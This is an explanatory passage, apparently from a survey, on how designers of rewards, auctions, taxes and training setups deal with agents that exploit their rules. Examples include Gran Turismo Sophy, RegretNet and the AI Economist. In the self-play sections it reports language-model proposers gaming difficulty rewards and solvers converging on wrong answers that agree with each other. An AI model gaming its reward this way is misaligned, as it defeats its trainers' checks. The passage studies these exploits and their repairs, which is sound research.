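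The hiders were building shelters by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million games to build shelters and about 100 million to use ramps. *AgentGarten* cautions that this is not a direct comparison of learning efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with random behavior while the new ones already knew what ramps and walls are for.

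Agents like these would give a designer who relies on watching play much less time to notice an exploit. But their playbooks are in plain language, so the designer can read the lessons the agents have drawn, which is impossible with the 2019 agents.

### A racing agent between reckless and timid

A program can check whether a seeker sees a hider in hide-and-seek, but good sportsmanship in a race is harder to check. Sony's AI division faced this problem when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) explains how the team set the agent's rewards.

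The main reward was the distance the car had advanced along the track since the last observation. On its own, this would have encouraged several kinds of bad driving, so the designers added other terms:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| **Cutting corners** | No reward for progress while off the track, and a penalty that grows with speed and time off it |
| **Following a fast rival without trying to pass** | A reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, and an equal loss for losing ground |
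| **Hitting other cars** | A penalty for any collision, with extra penalties for some kinds |

The reward for gaining ground changes the agent's incentives, much as Google's next-price rule changed those of search advertisers. The agent also loses reward when it loses ground, so it gains little by dropping back and passing the same car again.

Collisions were the hardest part. Racing rules allow some accidental contact, and human stewards decide which contact to penalize based on who was at fault and how it affected the other car. But the game gave the agent only a signal that two cars had touched.

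Wurman and colleagues first tried to calculate blame from the situation on the track. As they made these calculations more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. This is probably because the agent learns to avoid contact for which the formula blames it, and can exploit any gap between the formula and a steward's judgment. For the final races, the designers penalized the agent for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added penalties for contact that stewards would probably find unacceptable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists among Sophy's rewards both a constant penalty for any collision and a complex one based on estimated fault.

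The simpler rule penalizes the agent even when another driver hits it. This is unfair, but an agent in training can't opt out. The risk is that it becomes too cautious to race. According to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary of the research, drivers become timid if the penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low.

To test the effect of the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained versions of the agent without some of them. Four copies of each version raced against four copies of the final agent, and the researchers counted points and "questionable collisions", a rough guide to what stewards might punish. The agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards again found them much too unsportsmanlike.

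The agent's opponents in training also affected how it treated other drivers. Self-play alone did not work, because copies of the agent all brake at nearly the same point. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier, and an agent trained only against its copies then runs into the back of the car and gets the penalty. The designers therefore added earlier versions of the agent and the game's own, slower drivers. Training only against the game's drivers made the agent too aggressive, while training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

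### Two races against people

On July 2, 2021, four copies of Sophy raced a team of four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. The humans won by 86 points to 70. In a rematch on October 21, Sophy won by 104 to 52.

Between the races, the designers improved the training scenarios and the mix of opponents, enlarged the neural network, and made small changes to the rewards and to what the agent observed. They also replaced the separate policies for driving alone and in traffic with a single policy, except at the start of one track. Since they changed so much at once, we can't tell from the scores which change mattered most. The scores do show that the first race was a useful test, because the human drivers had no reason to make the agent look good.

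Sophy still made excessive contact at times after the rewards were repaired. On the Sarthe track, where the October contest had the most incidents, Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact. The human team received one penalty and two warnings.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the project used human expertise everywhere, from the rewards to the choice of the final agent. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, Wurman and colleagues reply that they needed human judgment because nobody has defined sportsmanship precisely, and because people drive differently from the AI drivers used in training. The stewards watched play, a job that no formula in the reward could do.

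Trainers can also choose among versions of an agent, whereas an auctioneer cannot choose the bidders. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) trained an agent that races using images, and selected a saved version that spent less time in contact with other cars than the worst human observed. That version still spent more time in contact than the human champion did.

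### Language models that set their own problems

People wrote the rules and tasks for hide-and-seek and Gran Turismo. In some language model training, a model writes the tasks too. One reason is that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because no attempt earns a reward. Another copy of the model can write easier problems to help it learn to solve the hard one.

The proposer is the model that writes the problems, and the solver is the model that tries to solve them. The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer usually earns reward for problems of the right difficulty, so it has to keep adjusting the difficulty as the solver improves.

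*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer more than the solver's, since both usually start as the same model. Many systems therefore use an outside checker to mark the answers. In mathematics this can be Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In programming, a computer can run the code.

Even a perfect checker does not tell the proposer which problems are worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean. The solver makes eight attempts at each new problem, and the proposer's reward for difficulty is

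1 − (share of attempts that succeed).

The proposer's reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it gets right four times earns 0.5. The proposer therefore earns the most from problems the solver can barely solve, regardless of their topic.

In a long run with only this reward, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted theorems whose conclusions joined many claims with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had an "or" in their conclusions, but the share among the new ones rose to over 80%. Conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of these theorems, so it had more material to train on than before, but this did not help it solve the original problems.

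The collapse came only after about four million proof attempts. Bailey and colleagues think earlier studies missed it because their runs were too short. As in hide-and-seek, a designer had to train for a long time to see the exploit.

### A third role that scores relevance

In Bailey and colleagues' repair, Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer sees a problem that the solver has not yet solved and has to write an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the new problem from 0 to 1 for how relevant and clearly stated it is. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score.

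Suppose a tangled theorem scores 0.875 for difficulty but only 0.1 from the guide. Its reward is the product, about 0.09. A clear, relevant problem that the solver gets right half the time might score 0.5 for difficulty and 0.9 from the guide, for a reward of 0.45. The tangled theorem's reward is now much lower than the clear problem's, though it was higher before the repair.

The researchers developed the guide's instructions during a long test run. They read the problems that the proposer wrote, looked for flaws, and told the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. A fairly simple set of instructions turned out to be enough.

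In the main experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,323 problems. It made eight attempts at every problem in each round. They fitted a curve to the share of problems solved so far and used it to estimate where each method would level off:

- With the guide, the estimate was 67.1%, which is 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning without a proposer.
- Without the guide, but with the proposer still seeing unsolved problems, it was 65.5%.
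- With neither, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The guide's contribution is therefore modest. The estimates moved by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped half the data at random, so a gap of 1.6 percentage points is not much larger than the noise, although solve rates were higher with the guide throughout training. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more. Here the designer improved behavior by giving a participant more information, the opposite of hiding bidders' identities.

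After about 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each.

A simpler way to stop the proposer from exploiting its reward is not to train it. Bailey and colleagues also tried this. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the fixed proposer could write, and the results were worse than with a trained proposer, even one that had no guide and exploited its reward.

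The guide stays fixed during training. This was enough to restrain the proposer here, but Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require a guide that learns which stepping stones are useful. Such a guide would need its own reward, and the designer would have to consider how that reward might be exploited.

A common repair is to change the proposer's reward. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimization problems, and its reward multiplies scores for whether a problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code gives the right answer, and whether the problem's structure suits the solver's current level, so a high score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure a problem's usefulness directly. It compares how training on the new problem would change the solver with how training on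 a set of reference problems would change it, and gives the proposer a higher reward when the two changes point in the same direction.

### A filter on what enters training

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that better rewards are not enough and that the designer should also control which problems enter training. In the main experiment, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. A filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same thing both times.

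They compared this with admitting everything. They also tried two rewards for the solver. One paid for predicting the program's real output. The other never looked at the real output and paid for agreement: the solver gave 16 answers, and each earned the share of the 16 that matched it. The model started with an accuracy of about 0.14 and ended with these:

| Solver's reward | With the filter | Without the filter |
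|---|---|---|
| **Matching the real output** | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| **Agreeing with its own other answers** | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

Without the filter, the solver's accuracy fell almost to zero under both rewards, but for different reasons. When the solver is rewarded for agreement among its answers, it can earn the maximum by giving the same wrong answer 16 times, and within about 200 training steps it was doing so almost all the time. When it is rewarded only for matching the program's real output, the problem starts with the proposer. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's accuracy, so it fills the training data with programs whose output depends on chance or on details of the computer, which the solver can't reliably predict.

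A partial repair made things worse. Pu and colleagues tied the proposer's reward to real outputs but still rewarded the solver for agreement, with no filter. The solver collapsed faster than when neither reward used real outputs. The researchers attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner problems, on which the solver could more easily settle on one answer, right or wrong.

The filter removes an action, as the FCC did when it replaced free bidding with a menu of preset amounts. The guide changes a reward and leaves the proposer free to write anything. Pu and colleagues' results favor removing the action, at least for broken problems. They also repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language in which every program has exactly one output. Because this language ruled out ambiguous programs, a solver rewarded for matching real outputs stayed close to its starting accuracy even without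 the filter.

Lean gives a similar guarantee, since it accepts only valid proofs. This may be why Bailey and colleagues saw the proposer waste effort but did not see the solver's accuracy collapse. The proposer's tangled theorems were valid problems, so a filter that checks only validity would have accepted them. The two repairs deal with different exploits, and Pu and colleagues note that designers could combine them.

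A filter also has to be strict. Pu and colleagues let through a random share of the programs that should have failed, using the agreement reward:

| Share of bad programs admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.674 |
| **5%** | 0.668 |
| **20%** | 0.651 |
| **40%** | 0.004 |

When the filter admitted 5% of bad programs, the solver's accuracy barely changed, but the gap between its reward and its true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, the solver had lost the skill it was training for, yet its average score on a broader mix of tests was still slightly above where it started. That average fell below its starting level only at 70%, so a designer who watched only the average would have noticed the problem far too late.

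The strict filter did not seem to do much harm. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training data, and learning stalled. But admitting up to 20% of the bad programs did not increase that share, because most proposals were no longer at a useful level of difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead of loosening the filter. When they trained a model with the strict filter for 150 steps and then began admitting 5% of bad programs, its accuracy at step 450 was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for a model that kept the strict filter throughout.

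## Third view: let an algorithm search for the rules

Supporters of this view think designers consider too few rules. When participants exploit a rule, a designer working by hand usually tries one change at a time, although other changes might have worked better. An algorithm can test thousands of candidate rules on simulated participants and keep the one that comes closest to a stated goal.

The best auction rules become hard to work out by hand once there is more than one item for sale. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out which auction of a single item earns the seller the most. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the best auction is Vickrey's with a minimum price of 0.5, which raises the seller's average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. The same problem with two bidders and two items is still only partly solved, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025)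 point out in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the use of neural networks to design rules.

### Auction design as an optimization problem

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed leaving such problems to a computer, an approach called automated mechanism design. The unknowns are the outcome and the payments for every possible combination of reports. Let *pᵢ*(*v*) be what bidder *i* pays when the reported values are *v*, and let *uᵢ*(*vᵢ*; *r*, *v*₋ᵢ) be the profit of a bidder whose true values are *vᵢ* but who reports *r* while the others report *v*₋ᵢ. The computer has to

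maximize the average of *p*₁(*v*) + … + *pₙ*(*v*)

subject to two conditions for every bidder, every true value, every false report *vᵢ*′ and all reports by the others:

*uᵢ*(*vᵢ*; *vᵢ*, *v*₋ᵢ) ≥ *uᵢ*(*vᵢ*; *vᵢ*′, *v*₋ᵢ)

*uᵢ*(*vᵢ*; *vᵢ*, *v*₋ᵢ) ≥ 0.

The first condition makes the auction strategy-proof, and the second ensures that an honest bidder never loses by taking part.

If values come in a few fixed levels, a standard linear optimization program can find the answer, but the number of conditions it must satisfy grows very fast. With three items and five levels for each, a bidder has 5³ = 125 possible lists of values, so two bidders have 125² = 15,625 combinations. In each combination, either bidder could tell 124 different lies, which makes about 3.9 million truthfulness conditions. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports that a problem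 of this size took 69 hours to solve.

### A penalty for rewarding lies

Their own method, RegretNet, replaces the millions of conditions with a penalty. It measures each bidder's regret, which is the most the bidder could gain by lying while the other bids stay fixed, averaged over all the values the bidders might have:

regretᵢ = average of [the highest *uᵢ*(*vᵢ*; *vᵢ*′, *v*₋ᵢ) over all reports *vᵢ*′ − *uᵢ*(*vᵢ*; *vᵢ*, *v*₋ᵢ)].

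The auction is strategy-proof if every bidder's regret is zero.

The first-price auction shows why the penalty is necessary. If two bidders with values between 0 and 1 bid honestly, the seller collects the higher value, 2/3 on average, compared with 1/3 in Vickrey's auction. A search that maximized only revenue from honest bids would therefore choose the first-price auction, in which nobody has a reason to bid honestly. A bidder with a value of 0.7 who faces a bid of 0.5 earns nothing by bidding 0.7, but could earn almost 0.2 by bidding just over 0.5. This missed gain is the bidder's regret, and it averages 1/6 per bidder. If the search subtracts *λ* times the total regret, the first-price auction scores 2/3 − *λ*/3 and Vickrey's still scores 1/3, so Vickrey's scores higher once *λ* is above 1.

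RegretNet uses two neural networks. One turns the bids into each bidder's chance of getting each item. The other sets the payment as a fraction of what the bidder said those chances were worth, so an honest bidder cannot expect a loss. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw random values for the bidders.
2. Search for each bidder's most profitable lie by adjusting its report in small steps.
3. Adjust both networks to raise revenue minus the penalty.
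4. From time to time, increase the weight of the penalty if regret remains.

On the problem that took the slower method 69 hours, RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in just over nine hours. The slower method's auction also has some regret, because real values can fall between its five levels. RegretNet also recovered almost all the best auctions that theorists had worked out for several items, and found promising ones for cases as large as five bidders and ten items.

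The drawback is that the auctions are only approximately strategy-proof. Vickrey's proof covers every possible lie, but RegretNet's second step may miss a profitable one, which makes the auction look safer than it is. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that the penalty's settings control the trade-off between regret and revenue, so the designer also has to decide how much regret to accept. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), which still uses RegretNet for comparison, tolerates a regret of 0.0001. It also reports that formal verification took between 21 and 100 minutes for ten learned auctions, so designers can at least check small ones afterwards.

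### Designers and agents that learn together

RegretNet can look for lies directly because a bidder only has to choose a report. An agent in a training environment chooses thousands of actions in a row, and a designer usually has to let agents learn under a set of rules to see what they will do. This creates one learning problem inside another. The designer looks for the rules *η* that

maximize *J*(*η*, *θ*), where *θ* is what the agents do once each has learned to maximize its own reward under *η*.

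Fully training the agents for every candidate set of rules would take far too much computation, so the designer and agents usually learn at the same time. This is unstable because different actions start to earn reward whenever the designer changes the rules. The designer then evaluates the new rules using agents that are still adapting to the old ones.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows the difficulty in a small game called Escape Room. In one version, each of five agents can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if two others pull a lever and lose 1 each. The designer can give an agent a bonus of up to 2 for an action. The designer's best plan is to give two agents slightly more than 1 each for pulling the lever. The other three then earn 30 in total, and subtracting the 2 lost by pulling the lever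 and about 2 in bonuses leaves about 26.

A designer that uses ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates each payment by what happens in the same game. But the agents respond only many games later, after they have learned from the payment, so at first the payment looks like a pure loss. Only one of eight such designers succeeded, and it had the same random starting point as the run the researchers had used to tune the method.

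In Yang and colleagues' remedy, the agents play, learn from the result and play again. The designer is scored on how its payments affect the second game. It calculates how slightly different payments would have changed what the agents learned, and so how the second game would have gone. This designer came close to 26. It needs either access to the agents' internal workings or a good model of how they learn, and a trainer can get these more easily than a government can.

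*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier planner of this kind, which worked on the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each always gains by defecting. Learning agents ended up cooperating with each other 0.004% of the time without the planner and 98.7% with it. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection was rare and little punishment was needed. After the researchers turned the planner off, cooperation fell to 0.48%, but it stayed above 99% in a different game where mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium.

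### The AI Economist

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Salesforce and Harvard used two-level learning to design income taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Workers differ in how much they earn from a house, and labor lowers every worker's reward. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and the workers share the revenue equally at the end of the year.

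To keep learning stable, the researchers introduced the penalty for labor gradually and then exposed the workers to random tax rates. By the time the planner began to optimize, the workers had learned to respond to many different taxes.

They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax in a simpler economy where each worker makes a single decision. There, the planner's tax rates nearly matched the formula's. In the larger economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on the product of equality and total income, and by 8% on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

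The planner's rates were highest for middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and lowest in the brackets on either side. High earners learned to exploit rates of this kind by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. Two ways to earn 320 coins over two years compare like this:

| | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
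| **160 coins each year** | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| **300 coins, then 20** | 78 | 2 | 80 |

Workers did not do this under a version of the US federal tax, because its rates rise with income and uneven earnings only push more income into high brackets. The planner trained on workers who were using this exploit, so its gains over the formula include the exploit's effect. In this respect the search did better than a designer who calculates a tax and discovers the workers' response later.

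Two other results are less favorable. The first version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in simulation on the balance between equality and productivity. When people hired online replaced the simulated workers, the learned tax achieved about the same balance as Saez's formula, although it did better on the welfare measure that favors the poor. Yang and colleagues also rebuilt the planner in a smaller version of the economy, where it did not beat the US federal tax. Their own method beat the federal tax without needing to introduce taxes gradually.

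### Rules that people vote for

The AI Economist's researchers chose what the planner should maximize, whereas DeepMind researchers let participants judge the result. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-round game for four people. Each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10. They choose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule divides the fund among them. If the rule splits it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so everyone has a reason to let the others contribute.

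The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained an algorithm to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people, and used the new data to improve the simulation. In the tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a few more paid rounds. Each vote raised the chance of getting that rule by 25 percentage points, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

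| Rival rule | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| **Split the fund equally** | 66.2% |
| **Pay in proportion to coins contributed** | 60.8% |
| **Pay in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed** | 54.5% |
| **Let a trained person divide the fund** | 63.3% |

The people in the last row had about an hour's training and earned £2 per vote, so they had good reason to look for a popular division. The learned rule mostly rewards players for the share of their own coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. It was not always the favorite. When one player had 10 coins and the others had 2, it got 47.4% of the vote against the third rival, which was too close to show which rule voters preferred.

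Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players that maximized their own earnings. When one player had more coins than the other three, this rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, a strategy that should have won a majority of votes. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When all players had equal coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so the error in the simulated players mattered only in some conditions.

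In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to a game in which people receive shares of a common resource and decide how much to give back.

### Training against the worst plausible response

A designer without data on the participants can prepare for a range of behavior. Zhao, Trott and colleagues, in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train a designer to choose the rules *x*₀ that achieve

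max over *x*₀ of [min over *x* in *X*(*x*₀) of *u*₀(*x*₀, *x*)].

Here *u*₀ is the designer's payoff and *X*(*x*₀) is a set of plausible responses to the rules. A response is plausible if no agent could gain more than a small amount, *ε*, by changing its own behavior. The set includes every equilibrium, so the designer can't assume agents will settle on a favorable one. It also includes responses from agents that make small mistakes or whose aims differ slightly from those the designer expects.

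The algorithm finds bad responses by training the simulated agents on a mixture of their own reward and the designer's loss. It adjusts the mixture to limit how much reward they sacrifice to hurt the designer. Finding the worst response is intractable in general, but Zhao and colleagues prove that no-regret learning can approximate it efficiently for one broad class of games.

They tested the method in the AI Economist's simulation. All the learned taxes in the table below come from training on workers with a risk aversion of 0.23, and the scores are the product of equality and total income:

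| Tax | Risk aversion 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 326 | 527 | 162 |
| **Saez's formula** | 381 | 597 | 189 |
| **AI Economist** | 386 | 628 | 123 |
| **Trained on worst responses** | 375 | 646 | 164 |

A small increase in workers' risk aversion was enough to make the AI Economist's tax worse than no tax at all. Training on bad responses prevented this and lowered performance only slightly under the original conditions, from 386 to 375, a difference about as large as the noise. But the paper's claim that its method matches the best on every type of worker is too strong, because Saez's formula did clearly better with the most risk-averse workers.

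### A language model as the designer

These searches adjust numbers within a framework that people built. A language model that can write code can also change the framework. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), one model, Claude Opus 4.6, acted as a researcher and revised the setup in which another model writes programs for playing a game. The researcher could edit the second model's instructions, the feedback on its programs, the ready-made functions it could use and the number of attempts it had. It kept a revision only if the resulting program scored higher.

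In the main game, Cleanup, ten agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning costs an agent 1 and benefits everyone. Gallego gave the researcher one of two goals, to raise the total reward or to raise the reward of the worst-off agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the averages over two runs were:

| Setup | Total reward per step | Worst-off agent's reward per game |
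|---|---|---|
| **Designed by hand** | 1.93 | −159 |
| **Revised to raise the total** | 3.20 | −211 |
| **Revised to help the worst-off** | 3.16 | 290 |

When the goal was the total, the researcher told the second model to make some agents permanent cleaners. When the goal was the worst-off agent, it added a way to share the work in all four runs, including those with another model writing the programs. In three of the four, this was a rota. With agents numbered 0 to 9 and two cleaners at a time, agents 0 and 1 might clean for the first 50 steps, 9 and 0 for the next 50, then 8 and 9. The instructions given to the researcher never mentioned a rota. A method that revised only the second model's instructions did much worse, even with a similar number of trials.

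Aiming for fairness barely lowered the total with Gemini, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the total fell from 3.12 to 2.57. With a much smaller model, asking the researcher to help the worst-off agent produced a higher total (1.71) than asking for a high total directly (0.87), though Gallego ran each only once. The goal a designer cares about is therefore not always the best one to give the search.

Gallego compares the researcher to a mechanism designer, but the experiment leaves out the hardest part of mechanism design, which is writing rules that self-interested agents will follow. A single program controls all ten agents, so no agent can refuse to clean when its turn comes. The game's rules and rewards also stay fixed. The results show only that a language model can search a large space of setups and find different solutions for different goals.

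A researcher that edits code might also raise its score by cheating. Gallego prevented it from changing the game or the scoring, then inspected the final setups from all 12 runs and found no cheating.

### Errors in the simulated agents or the goal

The main objection to this view is that a search finds the best rules for its simulated agents and its stated goal, so any error in either carries over to the rules. The search can also make an error worse. Among thousands of candidate rule sets, one may score highest because it benefits most from the error.

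Yang and colleagues' tax planner, which also maximized equality times total income, briefly exploited that objective in the same way. Early in one run, it taxed high earners until incomes were almost equal. Its score peaked after about 1,300 games, before the workers had adjusted. They then worked less, and productivity reached its lowest point near game 8,900. The planner later changed its rates and production recovered, but a search that stopped at the peak would have selected a harmful tax.

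Simulated agents may also lack actions that real participants have. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on workers having no responses beyond those in the simulation. The simulated workers can shift income between years, but they can't hide it or move abroad. Training on worst-case responses doesn't fix this, because it covers only bad uses of actions already in the model.

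Supporters can reply that designers who work by hand rely on models too, often simpler ones. Saez's formula assumes that workers don't affect one another, but in the AI Economist's simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income also hurt the poorest workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. Koster and colleagues' results suggest that designers can reduce the error by training on data from real participants and testing the rules on new participants. Letting participants vote spares researchers from choosing the goal, although, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, a majority may favor itself at a minority's expense.

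The objection about simulated agents is weaker when the participants are AI agents in training, since the designer can test candidate rules on the same kind of agent that will later train under them. But the search must then train agents under each candidate set of rules long enough to reveal exploits that appear late, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek.

A better simulation would not correct errors in the goal. A search for racing rules, for example, would still need either a reliable formula for sportsmanship, which Gran Turismo's designers lacked, or a steward to judge every candidate. Koster and colleagues recommend their method only for proposing rules, and would let people decide whether to adopt them.

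## Fourth view: shape the agents and their training partners as well as the rules

The searches described above change only the rules. The fourth view is that the designer should also shape the agents, because the same rules can lead to very different behavior.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each earns a reward of 1 if they pass without bumping. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A robot that trains with copies of itself settles on one side. If half of all robots have settled on each side, each robot bumps into half of the new partners it meets, even though it has learned a best response to its training partners. A designer could add a rule that robots must keep left, but a complex game has too many conventions like this to write down.

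One such game is Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so winning almost always takes cooperation. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned a version in which players cannot talk, purely by self-play. An agent based on human games lost by a wide margin when it played against copies of DORA, but a single DORA among agents based on human games did no better than average. The rules were the same in both cases, but DORA had learned an equilibrium far from human play.

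Training partners can matter just as much. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to cooperate if half their games were against varied fixed strategies, but to defect if they trained only against another learner.

### The argument against training agents for a fixed world

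In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call AI development "solipsistic" when it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Developers train language models on stored text and then on a frozen model of what people prefer, and measure them with fixed tests. None of these changes in response to the language model, but people, organizations and other AI systems do.

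In an imagined example, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to get more tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system is doing well by its own objective.

Trivedi and colleagues call optimization of this kind self-undermining. When an agent exploits a pattern more aggressively, its results in the real world change by

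(the direct effect if nobody reacts) + (the effect of other people's and systems' reactions).

Training on past records captures only the first term. Suppose one more phantom booking would win an app's users 1 extra table, but the restaurants' reaction would lose them 1.5. Training would show a gain of 1 when the users actually lose 0.5. The proof assumes that the reactions are harmful and strong, so it shows when the problem arises but not how often.

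Releasing a powerful agent can also move a society from one equilibrium to a worse one. The paper measures this risk as welfare in the old equilibrium minus welfare in the new one. The shift can happen even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly, and it may be hard to reverse once people have adapted.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that it is hard to train the agent to predict how others will react, because there are no past data on a world that contains the new agent, and others may react to the predictions themselves. Even perfect predictions would not give the people affected a way to contest the agent's decisions.

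The paper therefore asks developers to test agents against counterparts that adapt to them, to protect people's skills and their ability to make decisions, and to design institutions along with the agents. Its examples of institutions include:

- grading criteria that change as the agent learns
- rules for bidding and reputation in markets where agents trade
- prediction markets, which pay according to real events instead of a measure that agents can game
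- bodies that classify agents' behavior quickly enough for other agents to rely on the result

Much of this is mechanism design, so rules still matter on this view. The objection is to designing agents as though the rules and the other participants will stay the same.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition will weed out uncooperative agents only if participants meet repeatedly, recognize one another and punish bad behavior. AI agents often interact anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or release them under another name. This is a good reason not to rely on competition, but it doesn't show that any particular way of training agents works better.

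### Staying close to human play

One method is to penalize an agent for departing from human behavior. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first train a model to imitate recorded human games. Its policy, *τ*, gives the probability that a person would make each move. The agent then looks for a policy *π* that maximizes

*u*(*π*) − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*).

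Here *u* is the average payoff against the other players, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *π* is from *τ*:

*D*(*π*, *τ*) = sum over all moves *a* of *π*(*a*) × log[*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)].

It is zero if the agent plays exactly as people do, and large if the agent often makes moves that people rarely make. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) × exp(payoff of *a*/*λ*).

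Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. The agent's best policy is then:

| *λ* | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| **1** | 11% |
| **0.1** | 23% |
| **0.01** | Over 99.9% |

The agent mostly copies people when *λ* is high, but when *λ* is low it mostly follows the payoff and uses human habits only to choose between moves of nearly equal value.

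An agent can become stronger and more human-like at the same time. When Jacob and colleagues added this kind of planning to imitation models for chess and Go, some versions beat the original model in over 90% of games and also predicted human moves better. This is probably because good players plan ahead, which imitation alone captures poorly.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus that was trained with the penalty. When it plans a move, it models the players with a range of *λ* values, so some stick to human habits and others calculate more. It then uses a low *λ* to choose its own move, so it can predict human-like behavior from others without copying people's mistakes.

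Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. To reduce the risk of collusion, they paid people by the hour rather than by results. With seven players, an equal share of the points in each game was 14.3%.

| Agent | Average share of points |
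|---|---|
| **Diplodocus, higher *λ* in training** | 27% |
| **Diplodocus, lower *λ* in training** | 26% |
| **Trained against imitations of people** | 23% |
| **DORA** | 13% |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but the tournament doesn't show that it was better than the agent trained against imitations.

Starting from human play was not enough. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began by imitating people but had no penalty for departing from human moves, and it drifted away from human play during training. Against a mixed group of AI agents, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a later agent that also negotiated with people in ordinary language.

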